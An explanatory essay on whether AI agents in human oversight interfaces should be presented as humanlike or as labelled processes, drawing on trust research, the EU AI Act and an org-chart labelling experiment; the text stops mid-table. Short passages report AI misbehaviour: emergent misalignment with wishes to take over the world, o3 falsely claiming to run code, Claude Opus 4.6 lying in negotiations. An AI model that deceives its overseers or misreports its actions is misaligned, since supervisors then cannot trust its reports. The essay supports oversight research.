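# Humanlike and Non-Humanlike Presentation of AI Agents in Human Oversight Interfaces

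## What supervisors of AI agents do and what the interface shows them

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by planning its own steps and carrying them out, usually by operating other programs. A human supervisor has to check that work. Because the agent is a language model on a server and the code around it, the supervisor never sees it directly and relies on an oversight interface, a screen that shows the agent's activity and lets the supervisor approve, correct or stop it. The designer of the interface has to decide how much the agent should look and sound like a person.

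An agent that matches a company's incoming invoices to its purchase orders and drafts payment approvals could be presented to its supervisor in different ways. One screen might show "Alex, Accounts Payable Specialist", with a portrait and a message that says "I've checked this invoice and it looks fine. Shall I send it for payment?" Another might show the same agent, with the same model and code, as "Invoice matching". This screen names the manager who owns the process, lists the agent's permissions (it may read orders and draft payments but not release them) and logs its actions on the same invoice: invoice opened, order found, amounts differ by €240, draft created. It isn't obvious which supervisor would catch the discrepancy, because Alex's message is easy to read but doesn't mention the €240 difference, while the log includes it in a line that a busy person could skim past. Both screens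 are invented, but vendors do sell "AI employees" and some consumer agents have cartoon faces.

### The supervisor's work

This definition of an agent excludes much AI software. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about the coding agents they use at work, and did not count tools that only auto-complete code. The supervisor of a conventional system judges a single output, such as a risk score, whereas an agent produces a stream of intermediate actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these actions arrive faster than people can meaningfully review them. Some, such as deleting a file or making an unauthorised payment, cause harm before there is any final output to review.

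Oversight means supervision of an AI system by a person with the authority to change or stop what it does. An accounts clerk who can read an invoice agent's log but cannot hold a payment is therefore an observer rather than an overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) add in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that oversight is deliberate and often explicitly assigned.

The most visible task is approving single steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer much as a person would, lists the usual controls: a preview of the plan, a confirmation before an irreversible or ambiguous step, and a way to interrupt, pause or take over. The problem with confirmations is that there are so many of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked through many prompts stop paying close attention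 to what they approve. Faas and colleagues adopt a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that separates a person "in the loop", without whom the process can't produce an output, from a person "on the loop", who stands outside the process and can modify or override its results. On this view, a person who routinely approves every output is part of the process and provides no oversight. That seems right for routine clicking but too strict for a supervisor who reads each draft payment and sends some back.

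If an agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers should choose by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It also lets them relax approval for agents with a good record. The invoice agent might need no approval to read an order, but mandatory approval to pay a supplier whose bank details changed last week.

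A second task is watching a run as it happens, which the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning. They glanced at it, or took an unusually long run as a sign that something had gone wrong. Stepping in midway was also frustrating. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so the practical remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because these developers had divided their work into small tasks that finished quickly. If so, the finding may not apply to agents that run for hours. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, and the interviews date from July and August 2025.

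*AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for those longer runs. Its activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its requests to tools and the results. Other tabs show the time spent on each task, a detailed debug log and the files the agent has produced. The supervisor can interrupt the current turn by typing, or edit the task description, which the agent picks up on its next turn. A second language model audits the work against a list of criteria. Alongside these logs, the interface shows sub-agents, to which the main agent delegates work, as small avatars beside the main agent's "desk".

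The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They compared versions of the code and ran tests, and they found the code hard to follow because they hadn't written it. Each time the agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to review everything again, since the fix might have changed something elsewhere. Under that load they took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. An invoice supervisor who reads "matched to order, amounts checked" and looks no further is making the same mistake as the developers who relied on the plan.

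Review can also be an ongoing duty. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course who read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the job repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A redesigned interface with a conversation filter helped with the monotony, but the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback had any effect. This is a case study with only eight participants, but it does show that redesigning the screen can't make interventions visibly affect the system if they don't already.

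Supervisors do some of their work before the agent starts. Developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. The permission list on the "Invoice matching" screen shows the results of such work. Alex's screen has no obvious place for them, although a designer could add one.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

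The last task, stopping the agent, appears in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, build them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, sets out what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

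- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

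The article does not mention names, faces or voices, so a provider could offer either Alex or the labelled process, as long as the supervisor can do the five things on the list. The second item bears most on presentation, but it is weak because it requires only awareness of automation bias. A supervisor can know about the bias and still approve the two-hundredth invoice without reading it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism of governance frameworks in general, which specify what supervisors must be able to do but contain little about whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point.

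These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. Annex III covers areas such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. However, the amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, gives providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. An agent that matches invoices probably would not count as high-risk under either heading, so for its designer the article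 is mainly useful as a checklist.

### Humanlike cues

An anthropomorphic cue is any feature of the presentation that suggests a human. For an agent on a screen the main kinds are:

- appearance, from an abstract symbol to a photograph of a face;
- a personal name;
- a voice;
- wording, including "I", small talk and expressions of emotion;
- a role label, the category under which the interface presents the agent, such as tool, assistant, teammate or employee.

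Alex has all of these except the voice. A designer can vary each one separately, for example by dropping the portrait but keeping the name, writing the log in chatty sentences, or putting the full permission list under Alex's photograph. Comparing the two invoice screens would therefore be a poor experiment, because they differ both in their humanlike cues and in how much information they give the supervisor. If Alex's supervisor missed the €240, we couldn't tell whether the humanlike cues or the missing log caused the error.

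*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts cues differently, into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones, each on a scale from low to high. A generic avatar is low on the perceptual scale, and a face modelled on a known individual is high. The categories are broad enough to include hedges such as "maybe", the open expression of uncertainty, and output that looks like reasoning. When an agent writes "I'm not certain this is the right supplier", the sentence is therefore both an anthropomorphic cue and a useful warning, and a designer who removes everything humanlike has to find another way to give the warning.

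The cues also differ in strength. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated chatbot for investment advice. They independently varied its picture (a computer image or a photograph of a person), its name ("bot#156" or "David"), and its communication style (machine-like or human-like). Participants rated how human the chatbot seemed on a 7-point scale. Human-like communication raised the rating by 0.29 points, the photograph raised it by about 0.20, a borderline result, and the name added almost nothing (0.007). When the communication was machine-like, a chatbot with both the photograph and the human name scored no higher than the fully machine-like version.

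None of the three cues detectably changed trust in the advisor. People who perceived the chatbot as more human trusted it more, but people differ in how readily they see a machine as human, and the experiment couldn't randomly assign that perception. The participants were members of the public receiving a single recommendation, not supervisors looking for errors, so the study provides some evidence about which cues make software seem human but none about which cues make people miss mistakes.

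### Trust, reliance and telling right from wrong

*Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) defines trust as confidence in an entity, especially regarding the consequences of its actions. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, which captures subjective trust, or how much people say they trust the system. Reliance is behavior, meaning whether people accept, check or override the system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a broad impression and reliance as something researchers have to establish case by case.

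How much people say they trust an AI system can differ widely from how often they follow its advice. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of .425 between trust scores and following the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. It also found that people who used the evidence behind an answer tended to trust the system less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An employer would probably want a supervisor to check the system's claims in this way.

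Lucas and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lee and See, describe calibrated trust as trust that accurately reflects what the system can do. Calibrated reliance is the corresponding behaviour of accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail to calibrate their reliance through automation bias or by rejecting good output out of general suspicion, which also wastes time and money.

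Researchers measure calibrated reliance by giving people a mix of right and wrong outputs and counting what they do with each. Suppose three supervisors each see 96 drafts from the invoice agent, 48 right and 48 wrong, and accept or flag each one. Precision is the share of flagged drafts that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong drafts that the supervisor flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low.

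| Supervisor | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| B | 46 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| C | 47 of 48 | 15 of 48 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

The last column gives d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory of how well a person tells right output from wrong, independently of how readily that person accepts output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right outputs that the person accepts, F is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that one half becomes 0. A person who accepts right and wrong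 outputs at the same rate scores zero. Supervisor A accepts 43/48 of the right drafts (z = 1.26) and 5/48 of the wrong ones (z = −1.26), which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Supervisor B accepts 46/48 of the right drafts (z = 1.73) and 24/48 of the wrong ones (z = 0), which gives a d′ of about 1.7.

B relies on the agent most, accepting 70 drafts to A's 48, but lets half the wrong payments through. A company that counted only acceptances would still conclude that B's interface worked best. B's precision is even slightly better than A's, because B objects only in clear cases. C discriminates as well as A does but is more willing to accept drafts, a difference that d′ does not capture, and so lets through 15 wrong payments where A lets through 5. An interface could change either the supervisor's ability to tell good drafts from bad or the supervisor's readiness to accept drafts, so an experiment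 needs to report the raw counts or some measure of each.

The half-and-half mixture is also artificial, since nobody would keep using an invoice agent that got half its drafts wrong. If 10 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, a supervisor with A's rates catches about 9 of them and also flags about 103 correct ones. Precision falls from 0.90 to 0.08, while recall and d′ stay the same. High precision in a laboratory study with many planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a real accounts department would face. A supervisor with a hundred false alarms to clear would probably start accepting drafts more readily.

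These measures also leave out how much harm an error does and what happens after the supervisor spots it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it takes, and how well things recover afterwards. For the invoice agent, flagging a duplicate payment helps only if the supervisor can hold it before the bank sends the money.

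## Arguments for and against presenting agents as humanlike

Many of the current arguments about humanlike AI agents go back to the 1990s, when designers were debating software that recommended films and web pages. These arguments often treat two separate design choices as one: how much the software does on its own, and whether it looks or sounds like a person.

### The 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes

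In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes took opposite sides on whether people should control software step by step or delegate work to it. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built software agents that learned a person's interests and acted on them without being asked.

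Shneiderman argued that humanlike characters undermine people's responsibility for results. In his view, people take responsibility when they feel in control, and they feel in control when they can predict what the software will do. He argued that a humanlike character makes software harder to predict because it leads people to confuse human abilities with machine ones. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to disengage it, even if it could have helped them. He also thought that words such as "smart" and "intelligent" mislead designers into leaving important things out of the interface.

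Maes mostly conceded the point about appearance. She said most agents had no humanlike character and the most successful ones so far were nearly invisible. She defended delegation, arguing that people have more tasks than time and that a driver who hands a car to a mechanic doesn't want to direct each repair. But she insisted that users understand what an agent does and be able to take back control. Shneiderman welcomed this as the view of a "newer" Pattie Maes and quoted an older text of hers that described agents on the screen as living entities with animated faces. Maes replied that he was quoting her group's separate work on virtual characters.

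Maes seems to be right about delegation for this kind of work, because an invoice agent can't wait for someone to select every order. But the need to delegate is not a reason to give the agent a human name such as Alex. Maes also deliberately chose applications in which errors do little harm, such as suggesting a poor web page. A wrong payment does more harm, so the accounts clerk's role is closer to that of Shneiderman's control-room operators.

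Shneiderman described how Alan Wexelblat took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera during one of the debates. Most came out blurred because Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman held himself responsible for not explaining this, Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for poor feedback, but not the camera. He kept to that view in *Human-Centered AI* (2021), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, which argues that people, not machines, are responsible for what automation does. He expects future technologies to be "supertools" rather than teammates, and recommends activity logs modelled on aircraft flight recorders.

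In 1997 he judged that conversational and humanlike interfaces had failed commercially and weren't the future of computing. That forecast was wrong, as chatbots have since become hugely popular. But his argument about responsibility still holds, because a popular interface can be a bad one for checking work.

### The social habits people bring to machines

Someone in the audience objected that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from treating it as human. The objection drew on the social-response theory of computers that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had developed at Stanford. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argue that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know a computer isn't a person.

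In a well-known experiment by Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), people worked with a tutoring computer and then rated it. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, who review this research, add that people also applied gender stereotypes to the machines. As an argument for humanlike agents, the theory goes like this:

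1. People respond socially to machines, whatever the designer does.
2. They already have the skills that social responses need, such as taking turns and reading tone.
3. So a designer may as well use those responses.

Premise 1 is probably too strong. Akbulut and colleagues also report later work by Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), which suggests that people adjust how socially they behave to the cues a particular technology presents. If so, designers can reduce how socially people behave towards an agent, though not to zero while it writes in ordinary language, since language is itself an anthropomorphic cue. Lecture slides from Stanford describe DumT, a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers to favour the less humanlike one. When asked for a server configuration file, the model learns to start with the file instead of a greeting and an offer of help. According to the slides,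 this is possible without any loss of performance.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if premise 1 is true. In the tutoring experiment, a social habit made people's evaluations less candid. If Alex ends each batch with "How did I do?", the accounts department may collect flattering ratings. A form on a separate page might avoid that. A designer who believes Reeves and Nass therefore has a reason to remove some humanlike cues.

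Designers may also be able to reduce the social response without changing the agent's name or face. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, uses a theory by Epley and colleagues that people see human traits in things more when knowledge about humans comes to mind most easily, when they need to explain behaviour they find unpredictable, and when they lack company. Designers can address the need for an explanation. If a supervisor can see why a draft went wrong, they have less reason to explain the error by thinking of Alex as careless. This is a plausible guess at best, because Johnson writes about soldiers and military AI, and much of his article is conceptual.

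Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller studied good manners separately from human appearance in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004). In their experiment, an automated aid helped people diagnose engine faults during simulated flight tasks. The aid either waited its turn or interrupted and hurried them, and the researchers also varied how reliable it was. People diagnosed faults better and trusted the aid more when it was patient. They performed about as well with a patient but less reliable aid as with a more reliable one that interrupted.

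None of this politeness depended on a face or a personal name. An agent called "Invoice matching" could also hold its question until the supervisor has finished reading the current payment. Some of the benefit credited to humanlike agents may come from better timing. But etiquette also carries a risk, because the patient aid gained trust without becoming more accurate.

### Quick signals and trust after an error

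Another argument for humanlike cues is speed. A supervisor with two hundred invoices has little time, and most people can read a facial expression at a glance, so a humanlike signal should convey the agent's state faster than a log. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024) makes a version of this argument for pilots who fly alongside autonomous drones. The pilot has to perceive and anticipate the drone's behaviour correctly, and Johnson thinks anthropomorphic cues can help. The support he offers is mostly about people's impressions, such as finding humanlike assistants more intelligent and credible, rather than about whether people predict them correctly.

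A worried look on a colleague's face is informative because worry usually causes it, but on an AI agent's portrait the look means only what the designer has connected it to. If it appears when an invoice doesn't match an order, it helps the supervisor. An amber triangle would help too, as would the words "amounts differ by €240", which also give the size of the problem. Experimental evidence supports the idea that the information in a cue matters more than its human form.

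Another argument in favour is that a humanlike presentation could help keep useful systems in use after they make a mistake. People sometimes abandon good automation because they have seen it fail once, and a humanlike presentation might soften that reaction. Ewart de Visser and colleagues, who have run experiments on trust after errors, call this trust resilience. The worry about abandonment is reasonable. An agent that gets 98% of its drafts right has only a 13% chance of completing a hundred drafts without an error (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), so a supervisor who gave up at the first error would usually do so within the first hundred.

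How much trust should survive an error depends on the agent's record, though. Suppose an agent is either good, with errors in 2% of drafts, or bad, with errors in 20%, and the supervisor starts by thinking both are equally likely. An error on the first draft makes "bad" ten times as likely as "good" (0.20 ÷ 0.02). The same error after fifty correct drafts leaves "good" about 2,500 times as likely as "bad", because a bad agent would almost never get fifty in a row right. Alex's portrait looks the same in both cases, so any trust it adds would benefit a bad agent as much as a good one. A running count of errors would let the supervisor tell a good agent from a bad one.

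### Predicting a language model in human terms

The newest argument for thinking of agents as humanlike is based on how developers train them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, make this argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue, and doing that well requires modeling the people and characters in them. In post-training, developers refine one of those characters, called the Assistant in the paper. Marks and colleagues conclude that someone who chats with Claude is dealing mainly with the Assistant, and that its character traits are a good guide to what it will do.

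Marks and colleagues do not claim that the general idea is original. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors had described chatbots in similar terms in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In their view, people can use words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character that a model plays without claiming that the model itself has beliefs or wants. Marks and colleagues similarly think it may be a mistake to anthropomorphise the model but sensible to anthropomorphise the character.

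Emergent misalignment is some of the most striking evidence for presenting agents as humanlike. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious, so someone who thought of the model as having a character could have expected this. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not show this broader change. That also fits the comparison with a person, since someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions.

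Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how complete this account is. They list mistakes that look nothing like human ones and attribute most of them to the limits of the model behind the character, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the idea, also raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make AI systems less like personas.

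The persona account, if it is right, supports reasoning about agents in human terms, but not necessarily giving them portraits or job titles. A supervisor can reason in human terms about a process called "Invoice matching". The account also gives a reason to be wary of humanlike wording. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The persona account explains this easily, because the model draws on human characters and people do deliver things in person. Reasoning in human terms can therefore help a supervisor predict what an agent will claim to have done, but it can't confirm that the agent did it.

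### What humanlike cues wrongly suggest

One argument against presenting agents as humanlike is that it creates misleading expectations. People use what they know about other people to guess what they can't see about a humanlike agent. Agents differ from people in many of these hidden respects, including abilities, memory and motives, so supervisors who guess this way will expect the wrong things and check in the wrong places.

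Akbulut and colleagues report that voice assistants' fluent speech leads users to expect competence where the system is likely to do badly. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend the criticism to vocabulary. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 advice that a programmer tempted to call a routine "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034" and see whether it still seems to understand anything. The same test would also suit an agent presented as "Alex, Accounts Payable Specialist".

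People also assume continuity. One chatbot user in UX Magazine's *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI* praised good output so that the system would remember the preferred tone. A colleague would probably remember, but a chatbot can do so only if the product stores information between conversations. Shanahan et al. give an example within a single conversation. A chatbot playing twenty questions may not have chosen an object at the start, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the clues.

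*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes journalists who mistook a chatbot's generated apology for a company statement. People had used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and girls. In January 2026, major outlets reported that Grok had apologised or that xAI was repairing its safeguards. xAI had issued no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and the generated text included a line about xAI reviewing the matter. Similarly, a supervisor who reads "Sorry, I've corrected the supplier record" cannot tell whether the record was changed without checking the log.

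Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, doubts that people easily mistake software for a person. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, an exchange with Shneiderman, he reports that the Programmer's Assistant, a prototype with a personified interface, was very helpful and that nobody who used it took it for anything more than a "smart toaster". This answers the objection that people mistake software for a person, but not the objection about errors. The people in the tutoring experiment also knew that they were dealing with a computer. A programmer can know that an assistant is software and still guess wrongly which lines of its code contain the bug.

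Specifying the system's purpose resolves part of the disagreement. *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why* criticises Microsoft's Bing Chat for professing goals and desires that had no use in a search engine, but accepts that removing humanlike behaviour isn't the answer for companion chatbots. An oversight interface is much closer to a search engine than to a companion chatbot. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) blames a wider set of design choices, including single authoritative answers and opaque reasoning. Both of those problems could remain after a designer removed Alex's name and portrait.

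### Politeness, blame and discipline

Humanlike presentation may discourage checking, because querying a colleague's sums can feel like an accusation. Akbulut and colleagues note that people carry politeness conventions over to chatbots, where they serve no purpose. If supervisors feel that a query accuses an agent named Alex of carelessness, they will query fewer figures. This last step is the weak one, since a supervisor can thank an agent and still check everything. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The real danger of AI is treating it like a human* (2026) suggests asking "How was that generated?" instead of "Why did you say that?" When a total is wrong, the first question directs attention to the data and instructions, whereas the second invites another fluent explanation.

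Blame can also move away from people. In a 2024 article, Johnson claims that people feel less responsible for tasks when the interface is humanlike and use the agent as a scapegoat when it malfunctions, although he adds that humanlike decisions may make the designers and human teammates seem more responsible. Experimenters have measured such shifts in accountability. Bender and Inie object that humanlike language hides the people who build and use these systems. Maes had seen no special problem with agents, because people should be responsible for any software that runs on their behalf. That seems right about who should be responsible, but Shneiderman's complaint was about what people come to believe when the press describes the computer as responsible.

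Blaming a person often helps prevent repeat errors. A clerk who is warned about careless sums remembers the warning and takes more care in order to keep the job. An agent has no job to lose, and in many products it doesn't retain a reprimand after the conversation ends. A supervisor who blames the agent therefore leaves the cause of the error unfixed.

The persona account offers a partial reply. Developers shape an agent's character through training, which Marks and colleagues compare to the way parents and teachers shape a child's. Marks and colleagues also see a danger in mistreatment, because a model might come to portray an Assistant that resents its developer, though this is speculative. But a supervisor controls the agent through its instructions, its permissions and the stop button, not through training.

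### A fluent report with a wrong total

Suppose the invoice agent also writes a monthly spending report. The prose is clear and the report sensibly explains why packaging costs rose, but the total of fourteen invoices is €900 too low. Marks and colleagues give real examples of similarly uneven abilities. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the equation in its reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then reversed its answer. A better model or a calculator could fix the report's total, so the example mainly stands in for any mix of abilities that would be odd in a person.

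A supervisor who thinks of this agent as a junior colleague would make some good predictions and some bad ones.

| Expectation of a junior colleague | Does it hold for the agent? |
|---|---|
| The report will follow the brief and sound professional | Mostly, because developers train the model towards a helpful, professional character |
| Someone new to the job may slip on a sum | Yes, and it is a useful thing to expect |
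| Mistakes will be in the difficult parts | No: the analysis may be sound and the addition wrong |
| "I re-added the column" means that it happened | Not reliably: OpenAI's o3 has claimed to run code on a laptop that it didn't have |
| Under pressure to make the totals agree, it may fudge them | Possibly: in a business simulation with orders to maximise profit, Claude Opus 4.6 lied in negotiations |
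| A correction this month will carry over to next month | Only if someone adds it to the agent's instructions or stored memory |

Human terms predict fairly well what the agent will attempt and how it will word the result, but they predict poorly what it will get right. Marks and colleagues similarly say that their account predicts humanlike intentions, while the model's capabilities limit the execution. The most serious error in the table is about which parts are difficult. A supervisor who trusts the agent with easy work, as they would a colleague, would skip checking the addition and spend the time on the packaging costs, which were fine.

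Thinking of the agent as a tool is no safer here, because people expect computers to add correctly and to work as consistently as a spreadsheet formula. A supervisor who sees a plain process called "Spending report" might check the total less often than one who imagines a trainee. Shneiderman asked for predictable software, but a plain label doesn't make a language model predictable. A record of whether a calculator produced the total or the model wrote it as text would help more, and a designer can include it in either a humanlike or a plain interface.

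### Claims that experiments can decide

Some of this dispute is about values. No measurement of supervisors will settle who ought to answer for a wrong payment. Experiments can decide several narrower claims, provided that the agent makes the same errors in every version and the supervisors get the same information about them, apart from the feature under test:

- Supervisors catch a smaller share of errors when the agent has a name and a face than when it is a labelled process.
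- Thinking of the agent as a colleague moves checking from easy items to hard ones, and thinking of it as a tool moves checking away from arithmetic.
- People read a humanlike signal faster than a plain symbol with the same meaning, and just as accurately.
- After an error, humanlike cues make supervisors more willing to keep a reliable agent without making them more willing to keep an unreliable one.
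- Supervisors send back fewer bad drafts when the agent itself asks for approval than when a neutral form does.
- Patient, well-timed messages improve error detection as much without a name, face or voice as with them.

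## Choosing the agent's name and role: tool, teammate or employee

An agent needs a name on the screen, at least so that the supervisor can tell it from other agents, and most interfaces also imply a role for it. Vendors and employers have lately tended to describe agents as staff. Microsoft has marketed "autonomous agents" as a way to "scale your team", Amazon describes "intelligent teammates", and the bank BNY Mellon reports having "digital employees" in payments. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collect these examples and test how such labels affect the managers who check the work. Emma Wiles is a business professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank.

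They use "AI employee" to mean an agent that an organisation has given a standing role, for example with access to data, a set of tasks or some authority to act. It often runs the same software as an agent that a person operates directly. Their example is Heath Ledger, an invented accounts payable agent that is almost the same as Alex. It reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts approval memos. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but a human manager still has to sign off payments.

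In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that people who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but might come to think Steve had made it if they called the spreadsheet Steve. People who expect to answer for mistakes have a reason to look for them, so a label that shifts the blame could also lead them to check less. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's organisation has an agent called Kevin, and that people there ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

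### How common AI employees are

Before the experiment, 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance answered a survey. Of these, 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate.

Neither figure is a good estimate for companies in general. The researchers recruited through a firm that supplies business experts for research, and included only private-sector workers who manage or review others' work. The survey question also covered "org and/or work charts", so a manager whose company showed an AI step in a process diagram could reasonably have answered yes. Fewer managers would probably have answered yes if the question had covered only agents shown in the reporting hierarchy.

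The companies with agents on their charts are larger than the others (31% have more than 10,000 staff, against 17%), and their managers more often said that leaders present AI as a teammate (51% against 24%). But these managers also more often said that leaders present AI as a tool (76% against 56%), so a company can use both labels at once. They were also twice as likely to say that the company discourages AI use (18% against 9%). This is hard to reconcile with their other answers, and some respondents may simply have agreed with a lot of statements.

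Managers accept the idea of an AI employee more readily than its place on the organisational chart. Of the managers who later read about an AI tool and whose companies had no agents on their charts, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with an agent on the chart. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the chart is a way to make people feel easily replaceable.

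### The experiment with ALEX-3

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited everyone back for a review task, and 857 people took part. After excluding 44 who failed an attention check, the researchers analysed 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. They could highlight, flag and comment. The documents were the same for everyone, and only the account of who had drafted them varied at random:

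- In the AI tool group (261 managers), the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents and had only recently started using it.
- In the AI employee group (274), "ALEX-3, your AI employee" had drafted them. ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart.
- In the human employee group (278), a person called Alex had drafted them. Alex had the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart, and was a recent hire from another company.

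The main measure of review quality was F1, the combined score for precision and recall, which the researchers could calculate for 713 managers.

They also measured escalation by asking managers whether someone else should review the documents as well. Almost everyone wanted a second review when requesting one carried no penalty, so the researchers asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the tickets they had. Under these rules, 46% of the AI tool group requested a second review.

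Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

### No average effect, but worse checking in some companies

Across all 813 managers, the label made no detectable difference to review quality. Average F1 was 0.48 in the AI tool group, and the AI employee label changed it by −0.003 (standard error 0.019). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, which rules out an average loss of more than about 0.04. The estimated effect on escalation is much less precise, a rise of 2 points with an interval from −6 to +11.

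The label also matters less than how well reviewers check the work in general. Managers who thought they were reviewing a tool's output caught only 41% of the planted errors, though their time limit may have been tighter than the one they have at work. A company that only renamed its agent would still have reviewers who miss more than half of the errors.

The label did make a difference among managers whose own companies had agents on their org charts, a subgroup the researchers analyzed separately. They argue that "AI employee" means something to these managers, while to others it may just be an odd phrase in a survey.

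| Measure | AI tool group, companies with agents on charts | Effect of the AI employee label in those companies | Effect in other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
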